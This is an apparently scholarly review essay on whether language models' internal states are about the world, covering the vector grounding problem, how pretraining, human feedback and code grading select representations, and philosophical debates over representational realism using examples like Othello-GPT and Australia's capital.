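In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could have a meaning of their own, not just the meaning people read into them. He imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more unknown symbols, never to the things they name. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière ask the same question about the vectors in a model trained only on text.

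A thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller suggests that a language model's states are not about the world. Two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering the messages. Its replies may make sense to the person who reads them, but the octopus has never had anything to connect the signal "coconut" with coconuts. Bender and Koller think a model trained only on text is in the same position.

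Researchers use "grounding" for several things that don't solve this problem. A system might link the word "football" to a picture of one, to other words, to an entry in a database or to what a conversation partner means by it. Each of these links connects one representation to another, without explaining how any of them connects to actual footballs. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this last connection *referential grounding*. They argue that some language models have it, but they don't claim that these models understand anything. Cojocariu agrees in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* (2026) that only this kind is relevant, but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

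### Links to the world and a function of tracking it

Drawing on theories of content such as Shea's, Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for a state to be about something in the world:

1. The state carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes.
2. Evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carried this information.

They think language models meet the first condition because people wrote the training text, and the world shaped what they wrote. Even the order of words can reflect the order of events, as in "Veni, vidi, vici". The link is indirect, but many of our own links to the things we think about are indirect too. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because others have told them about it.

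Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, sees a difficulty here because a word is a poor sign that the thing it names is present. People often write about things that are absent, past, imaginary or false. This seems less of a problem for lasting facts, such as which city is a country's capital, than for passing ones. In any case, Coelho Mollo and Millière regard the first condition as easy to meet, because almost everything carries information about something. The dispute is mostly about the second condition.

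### What next-word prediction selects for

Many people think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, though it is Canberra. Suppose that in some training text, "The capital of Australia is" continues with "Sydney" 60% of the time and with "Canberra" 40% of the time. Pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss:

loss = −0.6 × log₂ p(Sydney) − 0.4 × log₂ p(Canberra)

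| Model | p(Sydney) | p(Canberra) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the text | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.97 bits |
| Almost always gives the true answer | 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.99 bits |

Pre-training penalises the truthful model on this phrase. Williams concludes that a model with no other training has the task of producing probable text. By this standard, a model that answers "Sydney" has made no mistake. Pre-training doesn't measure whether a continuation is false, so it can't select against one for that reason.

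Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a language model's *proximate* function is to predict the next token, but they think it can also have *ultimate* functions that it performs by predicting tokens. Any situation can be described in many ways, so a model that memorised every description would need much more capacity than one that tracked the situation and worked out the likely descriptions from it. Reducing the prediction loss is mathematically equivalent to compressing the text efficiently, so training should favour states that track whatever produced the text. Their main example is Othello-GPT, where tracking the state of the board helps the model predict moves. They make this argument more tentatively than their argument about later training, and only for limited domains.

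The argument is weaker for ordinary text than for Othello. Every synthetic game in Othello-GPT's training data followed the rules, so the record of moves always matched the board. But what people write about Australia depends on what they believe about it, and some of them are wrong. A model might compress such text efficiently by tracking who is writing, predicting "Canberra" as the capital in an atlas and "Sydney" in a careless forum post.

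Such a model might still have a state for the real capital. Atlases, embassy addresses and reports from parliament all depend on which city is the capital, so one state could help to predict them all. Williams describes a model that starts from the true relations between countries and capitals, then adjusts its answer when the text calls for someone who knows little geography. If this model wrote "Sydney" for such a character, its output would be a good prediction, but its state for the real capital would be wrong if it also registered Sydney. So even when a model's overall task is only about text, some of the states it uses for that task could be about the world.

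Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a prompt with several worked examples can set up a new task while the model runs, and that the model then selects activations that suit the task. This stretches the notion of selection, because giving a good answer doesn't cause any feature of the model to persist afterwards.

### What human feedback selects for

Developers usually train a chatbot further after pre-training. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and its scores guide changes to the model's weights. *Direct preference optimisation* leaves out the second network and directly makes the preferred answers more probable and the rejected ones less so.

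Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine raters who compare answers only for truth, and who therefore prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney" as the capital of Australia. Training then strengthens the states that lead to "Canberra" because those states carry information about the capital. The states acquire the function of tracking it, and the model can get capitals wrong without its states losing this function. Williams agrees that this kind of training can give a model tasks with standards of success outside language.

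The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that a relatively marginal procedure should determine whether a model's states are about anything, when pre-training is responsible for most of what models can do. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and content are separate. They argue that simple animals have states with content, and that a system could produce impressive results without having any such states.

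This answers Grindrod, but a 2026 conference paper, *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, raises a harder problem. It argues that the states of a pre-trained model represent which words occur together, and that human feedback shifts them towards representing what people believe. If the raters think the capital of Australia is Sydney, they will reward "Sydney", and nothing in the training will correct the mistake.

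To tell whether training selected a model's states for matching the facts or for matching the raters' beliefs, we can ask whether the rewards would have changed if the facts had been different but the raters had started with the same opinions. Raters who judge from memory would have given the same rewards, so training would have selected states for matching their beliefs. If they had looked up each answer in an atlas, the rewards would have changed because the atlas would have been different. The objection is therefore strong when raters rely on memory and weaker when they check. So feedback may make some of a model's states about the world and others about opinion, depending on the topic and how the raters worked.

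### What checkable tasks select for

Developers also train models on tasks that a program can grade, such as writing code that must pass tests. When the grader runs the code, the reward depends on what the code does, so a state that tracks the value a variable will have at some step could acquire the function of tracking that value. If the model gets the value wrong, the code fails, even if most programmers would have written the same code. What a program does is a fact about a small part of the world rather than about which words usually come next.

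The function covers only what the test checks. Suppose the model has to write a program that sorts lists, and the grader tries it only on short ones. A program that sorts short lists but fails on long ones would get full marks, so this training gives no state the function of tracking what happens to long lists. When a grader compares answers with a stored key, the reward depends on the key. If the key wrongly gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, the model would be rewarded for answering "Sydney". Training on code doesn't give the model's states for Australia the function of tracking Australia, however good the tests are.

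Coelho Mollo and Millière apply similar reasoning to images and robots. CLIP learns from images as well as text, but its training rewards only matching pictures with their captions. In the robot system SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps that a separate controller carries out. The robot's successes and failures never change the language model, so the body does not affect what the model's states are about. By contrast, RT-2's training adjusts a model that takes in images and instructions so that its actions achieve goals in the physical world. This training plausibly selects some of the model's states for tracking the objects it handles. Bodies and cameras are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding.

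### Which resemblance the model exploits

Williams approaches the problem through structural resemblance instead of information. Researchers have found, for example, that similarities between a text-trained model's vectors for words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive" have a modest but real match with similarities in how the colours look. This match might be a coincidence. Or the model might exploit a match between its vectors and the way people use colour words, which itself reflects how colours look. The match with the colours would then be only a side effect.

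To show that a model exploits a match with the world, researchers have to establish two things. One is *causal sensitivity*, which means that later steps respond to the relations among the model's states. If the colours of a person's neurons happened to match something in the environment, they still wouldn't represent it, because no process in the brain responds to a neuron's colour. Williams finds some evidence of causal sensitivity in an experiment by Jack Merullo and colleagues. When a model answered a question about the capital of Poland, certain layers added a vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in other contexts turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, and it often raised the right city's rank without making it the model's answer.

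The other is *success relevance*, which requires that the model do better at its task because its states match the structure in question. Whether a model meets this requirement depends on its task. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but the news hardly spreads and people go on writing "Warsaw". A model that still answers "Warsaw" would then fail at naming capitals but succeed at predicting text.

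He proposes an experiment for cases where the facts and the text differ, as they do for Australia. Researchers would alter the arrangement of a model's vectors in two ways, once to fit the real capitals better and once to fit the cities that people most often mention with each country. They would then compare how much each change improved the model's performance, measured by true answers if the model was trained on feedback about accuracy, or by predictions across many kinds of text if it had only pre-training.

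The result would be harder to interpret for the pre-trained model. Suppose moving Australia's vector towards Canberra improved the model's predictions of embassy notices and news from parliament. Someone who thinks the model represents only text could attribute the improvement to "Canberra" being the more common word in such texts. To answer this, researchers would need to show that a single state for the capital is used in all these predictions, including those about word combinations that weren't in the training text.

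*More than Correlation*, which Williams discusses, reports the closest existing experiment. It altered activations in two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, from which a probe could read a city's latitude and longitude. Shifting the activations away from the correct location made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while shifting them towards it helped only a little. So the models apparently use something that lies along the directions of these shifts. But both models had only been pre-trained, so on Williams's view the experiment should have measured how probable their answers were, not how true. It also didn't compare how well the activations match geography with how well they match patterns of words.

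### Borrowed meaning

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models avoid the grounding problem without solving it. In their view, people connect words with the world through experience and models use the text that results, so any meaning in a model's output comes from people.

Their framework compares two routes from a person's situation, h, to claims about the world. In one, the person consults reliable material and interprets it, which gives a set of claims P_human(h). In the other, the person prompts a model and interprets its output, which gives P_AI(h). The model's answer is sound if

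P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

and any claim in the first set but not in the second is a *hallucination*. If all the reliable sources give Canberra, "Sydney" is a hallucination. But in Williams's example, where hardly anyone has heard about Kraków, reliable sources still say "Warsaw". The model's answer is then false without being a hallucination, because a careful reader would have made the same mistake.

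This is a useful way to judge outputs, but it can't show that a model's internal states lack content. Floridi and colleagues deliberately leave out how the model works, and in their framework the user always turns the output into a claim about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that models depend on people for their links to the world, but they deny that this makes the meaning merely borrowed, since our thoughts about uranium depend on other people too. However, a person who reads about uranium also has other thoughts that don't depend on testimony, which a text-trained model lacks. Whether this difference matters depends on whether a state's function is enough to give it content, regardless of how the information arrives.

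Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that a state needs more than a function to be a representation. Wu distinguishes a *statistical encoding*, which compresses regularities in data, from a representation whose later use depends on what it is about. An error in such a representation has to count as a failure within the system's own organisation, and not only for an observer who notices the mismatch. This resembles Gładziejewski's condition that a system be able to detect its errors, and it has the same weakness, since a system can rely on a state being accurate without being able to detect when it isn't.

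### Similarity without a task

The Platonic representation hypothesis might seem to show that a language model's states are about the world. If networks with different designs and training data come to organise their inputs in the same way, they may do so because they are all approaching the structure of the world they share. Landau and Keren distinguish two readings. On the modest reading, the networks converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data. On the ambitious reading, they converge on reality itself. The hypothesis's proponents encourage the ambitious reading by comparing the hypothesis to the idea that successful scientific theories gradually reveal how the world is.

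Landau and Keren argue that similarity can't support the ambitious reading because it leaves the disjunction problem unsolved. Two networks trained on the same mistaken text might both relate "Australia" to "Sydney" exactly as they relate "France" to "Paris". The pattern of similarities in one network would match the pattern in the other perfectly, whether both networks misrepresented capitals or correctly represented what people write. We can't tell which without knowing what the states are for. Landau and Keren therefore suggest studying activations in particular tasks instead of comparing them in the abstract.

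### What each view says about "Sydney"

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia, and it answers "Sydney" because many people made that mistake in its training text. The views differ on what the internal state that produced the answer is applied to, and so on whether anything in the model has gone wrong.

| View | Target | Is "Sydney" an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Williams, for a model with only pre-training | The likely next word, unless the model exploits a match with real capitals | Not as a prediction, but a state for the real capital would be wrong if it registered Sydney |
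| Coelho Mollo and Millière, after feedback on accuracy | Australia's capital | Yes |
| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, after feedback | What people believe the capital is | Not if the relevant people believe it |
| Floridi and colleagues | Australia, but only through the user's interpretation | The claim is false, and a hallucination if reliable sources don't support it |
| Landau and Keren | Undetermined without a task | Undetermined without a task |

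The target may also be something we have no word for. In a post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models might divide up the world differently from us because their training rewards different things. A state we label "capital" might track something closer to "the city that matters most when people discuss this country". For Australia, "Sydney" could then be a reasonable value for that state, and the mistake would be using the state to answer questions about capitals.

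On views that rely on training history, two models with identical weights can also differ in what their states represent. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine two such models. One went through pre-training and feedback on accuracy, while the other went through only pre-training and reached the same weights by an extraordinary coincidence. Asked for Australia's capital, both would answer "Sydney". If the relevant state got its function from the feedback, it misrepresents the capital in the first model but not in the second. Because the weights are the same, only records of the models' training could reveal this difference.

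## Whether calling a state a representation reports a fact

Most views about "Sydney" assume that there is a fact about what the model's state represents, even if only the training records could reveal it. Some philosophers doubt that there is such a fact. Suppose an experimenter edits Othello-GPT's activations so that a probe decodes a white disc on D5 instead of a black one, and the network's top moves change to fit. We can describe all this in causal terms. Some records of moves produce a certain component in an activation vector, and changing that component changes the probabilities of some tokens. If we add that the edited vector represents a white disc on D5, we may be reporting a further fact about the network, or only describing the same facts in a convenient way.

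### The realist claim

On the mechanistic approach, an explanation that cites representations is accurate only if the mechanism contains parts whose function is to stand in for something. If the D5 component has that function, the causal description is true but incomplete, like a description of the heart that lists pressures but doesn't mention that it pumps blood. If nothing in the network has that function, the representational explanation is false, even if it predicts the moves well.

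Realists also hold that content doesn't depend on the observer. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, takes from Ramsey the principle that content "is not simply derived from our own interpretive activities". A researcher who confused D5 with D6 would be wrong about what the vector represents, and the network would still choose the same moves.

Richmond points out in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* that most work of this kind assumes representational explanations succeed by attributing a special property to part of the brain. If they do, someone has to say what that property is. In a passage Richmond quotes, Cummins calls the unexplained use of content an "explanatory loan" and considers a theory ill founded if nobody can supply the missing explanation. Ramsey's job description challenge is a demand for part of that explanation.

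### Content as a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan denies that there is any loan to repay. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, is a realist about vehicles but not about content. What she calls the *theory proper* has three parts:

- the mathematical function that the mechanism computes
- the algorithms, structures and processes by which it computes that function
- an ecological component, which mainly describes how internal states vary with features of the environment under normal conditions.

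She thinks these are enough to explain why a system succeeds at a task and why it sometimes fails. Talk of what its states represent is a *gloss* that scientists add for their own purposes.

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, describe two mappings in Egan's account. A realisation function maps physical states to vehicles, and an interpretation function maps vehicles to mathematical objects. Shea's toy, which moves until δ = t − r is zero, can illustrate both. The realisation function groups the voltages in each register into a few distinct states, and the interpretation function assigns a number to each state. Under these mappings, the toy subtracts. The claim that the number in t is the position of a charging point is part of the gloss. If an engineer put the same circuit in an oven, where r tracked the temperature and t held the setting of the dial, it would still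 subtract. Because content can change while the mathematics stays the same, Egan concludes that scientists don't identify a system's states by their content.

The gloss is still useful because it connects the computation to the ability scientists set out to explain and picks out the link in a causal chain that interests them. Heemskerk's example is a brain area whose activity varies with faces, but also with two dots above a curved line. On Egan's view, a scientist calls the content "face" because readers want to know about face recognition.

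In *Content is pragmatic*, Egan argues that even Shea's theory gets determinate content only by appealing to scientists' purposes. Shea's own view of the frog gives her some support, since on that view nothing about the frog determines whether the content is "fly" or "flying nutritious object". But under both descriptions, the frog is wrong when it snaps at a pellet, whatever a scientist's purposes are.

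Errors also test the theory proper. When a fault makes r too high, the toy stops short of the charging point. Egan can explain this without content, because r normally equals the toy's position and now exceeds it. A realist will ask why the first relation counts as normal. If it does because someone designed the toy to work that way or, in the case of a creature, because selection favoured working that way, then the theory proper already contains the kind of function that many realists use to define error. If "normal" means "usual", the theory does not easily fit states like the beaver's splash, which can be a danger signal even if most splashes are false alarms.

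### Finding vehicles without content

Mace and Roskies object that nobody can identify the vehicles first and add the content later. Experimenters look for neural signals that vary with a stimulus or an action, provisionally treat that stimulus or action as the content, and then revise their ideas about vehicle, content and function together. The proposed vehicle may change from a cell's firing rate to the timing of its spikes, or from one cell to a population. Because experimenters rely on content throughout the search, Mace and Roskies consider leaving it out of the theory a "verbal maneuver". They suspect that Egan will have to become either a pragmatist about vehicles too or a realist about content.

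Research on Othello-GPT fits their description. Researchers found the linear directions for the board only after they switched from looking for a disc's colour to looking for whose disc it was.

Egan, in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, agrees that theorists need such a variable, but says it is an objective determinant of content, not the content itself. This works for Othello, because it is a fact about the game whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, and a fact about the network that a direction varies with it, so both can go into the theory proper. Mace and Roskies even allow that a finished theory might describe the brain in purely causal terms. Their argument shows that content is essential for discovering vehicles, but not that the finished explanation needs it.

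Egan's realism about computation seems harder to defend. Shagrir points out in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* that if content helps determine which computation a system performs, the computation is partly a gloss too. The mappings raise a similar problem. Causal abstraction allows trivial matches between networks and algorithms, which Geiger and colleagues set aside because they explain little. If anything that depends on our explanatory aims is a gloss, then part of Egan's theory proper is also a gloss.

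### Cells that compute the same function

Heemskerk accepts Egan's standard for including content in the theory proper and argues that some neuroscience meets it. The standard requires scientists to distinguish states partly by their content, so that a change of content would change the system itself. It also requires that something other than the scientists' convenience determine the content.

His case is a 2017 study of face recognition in macaques by Le Chang and Doris Tsao. They described each face with 25 numbers for its shape, such as the width of the face, and 25 for its appearance, such as the texture of the skin. A face cell's response was roughly the dot product of these 50 numbers with the cell's own list of 50, called its axis. To see the point with two numbers instead of 50, suppose a face scores 3 for shape and 5 for appearance:

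shape cell: (3, 5) · (1, 0) = 3

appearance cell: (3, 5) · (0, 1) = 5

Both cells compute a dot product. Heemskerk argues that Chang and Tsao therefore distinguish them by what they encode and not by their mathematical function. He answers the possible objection that cells with different axes compute different functions by arguing that no mathematical principle determines the numbers in an axis. The numbers describe how the cell responds to features of faces, and without that information we can learn little from them about how the monkey recognises anyone.

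To meet the second part of the standard, Heemskerk restricts content to what earlier parts of the system can discriminate and later parts can decode. Researchers can often decode more than the brain does. In one study he cites, only some of the information experimenters could decode was related to behaviour. On Heemskerk's view, if the later layers of Othello-GPT read the board linearly, the content of the D5 component is "mine" or "yours" and not "black" or "white", even though a non-linear probe can recover the colour. Chang and Tsao could reconstruct faces from about 200 cells, but it was only a hypothesis that the monkey's brain decodes the cells in the same way. Heemskerk concedes that "face" is a gloss in this study, because the researchers never gave it the precise definition they gave "shape".

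The case shows that a good explanation has to mention features of faces, but Egan's ecological component can already include the fact that one cell varies with shape and another with appearance. Heemskerk finds that component too broad, since faces also co-occur with hands, which play no part in recognising faces. Facts about what later cells can decode would narrow it, but these are causal facts, which Egan could add to the theory proper without calling them content. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether the narrower relation should be called content.

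### Asking what the notion is for

Rosa Cao, a philosopher at Stanford, ties representation more closely to the work of scientists. Richmond reports that she argued in 2022 that whether a state is a representation depends on the explanatory context and on how scientists use it. In *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa quote her as wanting neural representations to "bridge" facts about wiring and the interpretations that defined what needed explaining. Their own example is the retina, where cells respond to pressure as well as to light, so we see spots of light when we press on our eyes. Because scientists are trying to explain vision, they say that these cells represent light. A realist would reply that the retina's function is seeing, regardless of who studies it.

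Cao thinks activity must meet two conditions to count as a representation of a variable. In a discussion published by Middlebrooks (2025), she says the harm comes from switching between senses of "representation" and pretending to have an explanation. Richmond notes that her two conditions make Cao's view look like another answer to the traditional question of what representation is.

He proposes to drop that question and ask what representational notions let scientists do. He answers that they let us use the structure of one domain as a model of another. If we found a computer on a beach, we could treat its electrical pulses as 1s and 0s and use logic to work out what it would do next. Researchers similarly described one part of the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device, in terms of an irregularity in the Moon's motion. When a mouse takes an efficient route home after foraging,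 the geometrical relation between its outward path and that route is a rough model of what its brain must work out.

In Othello-GPT, once we treat the vector as a board, we can use the rules of the game as a model of the later layers. We can work out on paper that a white disc on D5 should make B5, D3 and F5 legal moves, whereas with only the plain causal description we would have to trace the weights.

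Richmond calls his approach *methodological nominalism*. He thinks we can understand the science without appealing to a property of being a representation, though he doesn't deny that there is one. In his analogy, an ecologist can correctly explain that fish became scarcer because there were fewer trees, even though biologists tend to agree that neither "fish" nor "tree" picks out a single well-defined kind. For the same reason, he thinks that observing and manipulating neural activity is evidence that the activity exists, not that it has a special property. Drayson reaches a similar conclusion. On his view, calling something a misrepresentation marks it as a departure from the pattern that scientists want to model. For example, they may ignore an error due to tiredness but study why people see faces in electrical sockets.

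Critics argue that if Egan makes representation trivial, her view is no different from denying that representation exists, and that if she doesn't, realists can include her insights in their definition of it. Richmond's approach avoids both criticisms because he offers no definition.

But he also gives up a worthwhile question about how such systems differ. He accepts that being easy to model can't be what makes something a representation, since everyone's hippocampus would then represent everyone else's. He thinks the choice to describe the groove in the driverless car as standing in for the track, and the other car's rods as merely relaying the wall's pushes, is only a matter of usefulness. Yet the cars do differ, because only the one with the rods responds when someone moves a bend in the track. Gładziejewski's conditions describe causal differences of this sort, and researchers could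 test for them even if they called them something else.

### Ambiguity and one word in several fields

In *Precis of “Investigating the Concept of Representation”*, Favela and Machery discuss what to do about scientific concepts that are "unclear" and "confused", as critics say "representation" is. One proposal is to reform or eliminate the concept. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa reply that the ambiguity is unavoidable for now. Scientists use the concept to look for explanations of perception, memory and decision-making, and nobody yet knows whether those explanations will involve single cells, networks or processes over time. These abilities also lack precise definitions. A strict definition of representation could therefore rule out a promising line of research. For example, scientists might stop studying detectors because Ramsey denies that they represent.

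Scientists can usually recognise a successful explanation even if they can't specify what one looks like, although one commenter asks how they would. For example, a theory of working memory that let researchers predict and alter what a monkey remembers would clearly be progress, whatever kind of vehicle it involved. But Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa's defence works better for a field than for a single argument. A researcher who shows that activations carry information about truth, and then concludes that a model has beliefs, has changed the meaning of "represents" partway through the argument.

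According to Sprevak and Fallon, Nina Poth and Annika Schuster argue that the concept of representation used in AI differs fundamentally from those of cognitive science and scientific modelling in what it requires for content, misrepresentation and use. This fits the thin sense of the word. An engineer's scale model of a bridge has a user and can misrepresent the bridge, but machine learning researchers call an activation vector a representation even if nothing uses it and it cannot misrepresent anything. The argument fits less well with the interpretability researchers who do require use and possible error. In *The physics of representation*, Poldrack (2020) argues that states in brains and in artificial networks both qualify as representations. Poldrack, Poth and Schuster could all be right, because two fields can apply different concepts to similar states.

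### Agents and unity of purpose

Instrumentalists such as Daniel Dennett think that a system has beliefs and goals if attributing them captures a pattern in its behaviour. Because the pattern belongs to the whole system, they have to attribute the states together, as a reasonably coherent set. A realist can attribute them one at a time, so the D5 component could represent a disc whatever the rest of the network represents.

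In *Representation and Agency*, Shea argues that realists need a coherence requirement too when they call a system an agent. He gives the example of a buffet, where he wants to eat a lot but also wants his friends to think well of him. If he kept switching which goal he favoured, he would keep undoing what he had achieved. Agents therefore need mechanisms that keep the trade-offs between their goals fairly stable. Coherence is a matter of degree, and people are often incoherent. But the more complex a system's ways of choosing actions become, the more it needs such mechanisms to avoid undermining itself.

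Sprevak and Fallon suggest that realists might learn from this to attribute representations to agents "en bloc". Shea's claim is narrower, since he requires coherence for agency but not for representation in general. An AI system might rent a faster server to finish a job early, then cancel it an hour later to save money and lose the work. It might really represent both goals, but it would be a poor agent. To detect this, researchers would have to change how much the system values saving money and check whether all its later choices, not just one, shifted to match. The issue doesn't arise for Othello-GPT, which has no competing goals to reconcile.

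### What an experiment could decide

The table applies five of the views to the edit that turns D5 white.

| View | What it adds to the causal description | When the addition would be unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic realism | The component has the function of standing in for the disc, and is now wrong | If later layers don't use it as a stand-in |
| Egan | A computation and its correlations with the game; talk of discs is a gloss | If the gloss doesn't help relate the computation to legal moves |
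| Heemskerk | A content that later layers can decode, such as "mine" | If they can't decode it |
| Cao | A link between the network's wiring and the ability we want to explain | If the activity fails her conditions in that context |
| Richmond | The rules of Othello as a model of the later layers | If the rules predict the effects of edits badly |

Proponents of all five views can keep talking about a board because the edits worked, though they would have had reason to stop if the edits had produced random moves. They largely agree about what would happen in the network, so another edit is unlikely to support one view over the others.

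Experiments can settle some neighbouring disputes. Some researchers model cells in the motor cortex, which helps to control movement, as tuned to features of the body and the environment. Others model the whole area as generating commands by moving through a sequence of states. Recordings can provide evidence for one model over the other, and Richmond thinks philosophers should be arguing about this too. His claim about usefulness could also be tested by giving two groups of researchers the same facts about a network, one group in terms of activations and the other in terms of a board, and comparing how well they predict the effects of new edits. But if the second group did better, realists would say that describing a board helped because the network really represented one.

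Some realist claims can't be tested by any experiment on the system itself. One is that two models with identical weights can represent different things because they were trained differently. Gładziejewski's realism doesn't imply this, because his notion of function ignores history. He and Egan could agree on every causal fact about the edited network and still disagree about whether anything in it is wrong. For Egan, it is enough to say that the network picks illegal moves because the D5 component has the value that normally goes with a white disc. The word "normally" is a realist's best starting point for showing that this explanation leaves something out.
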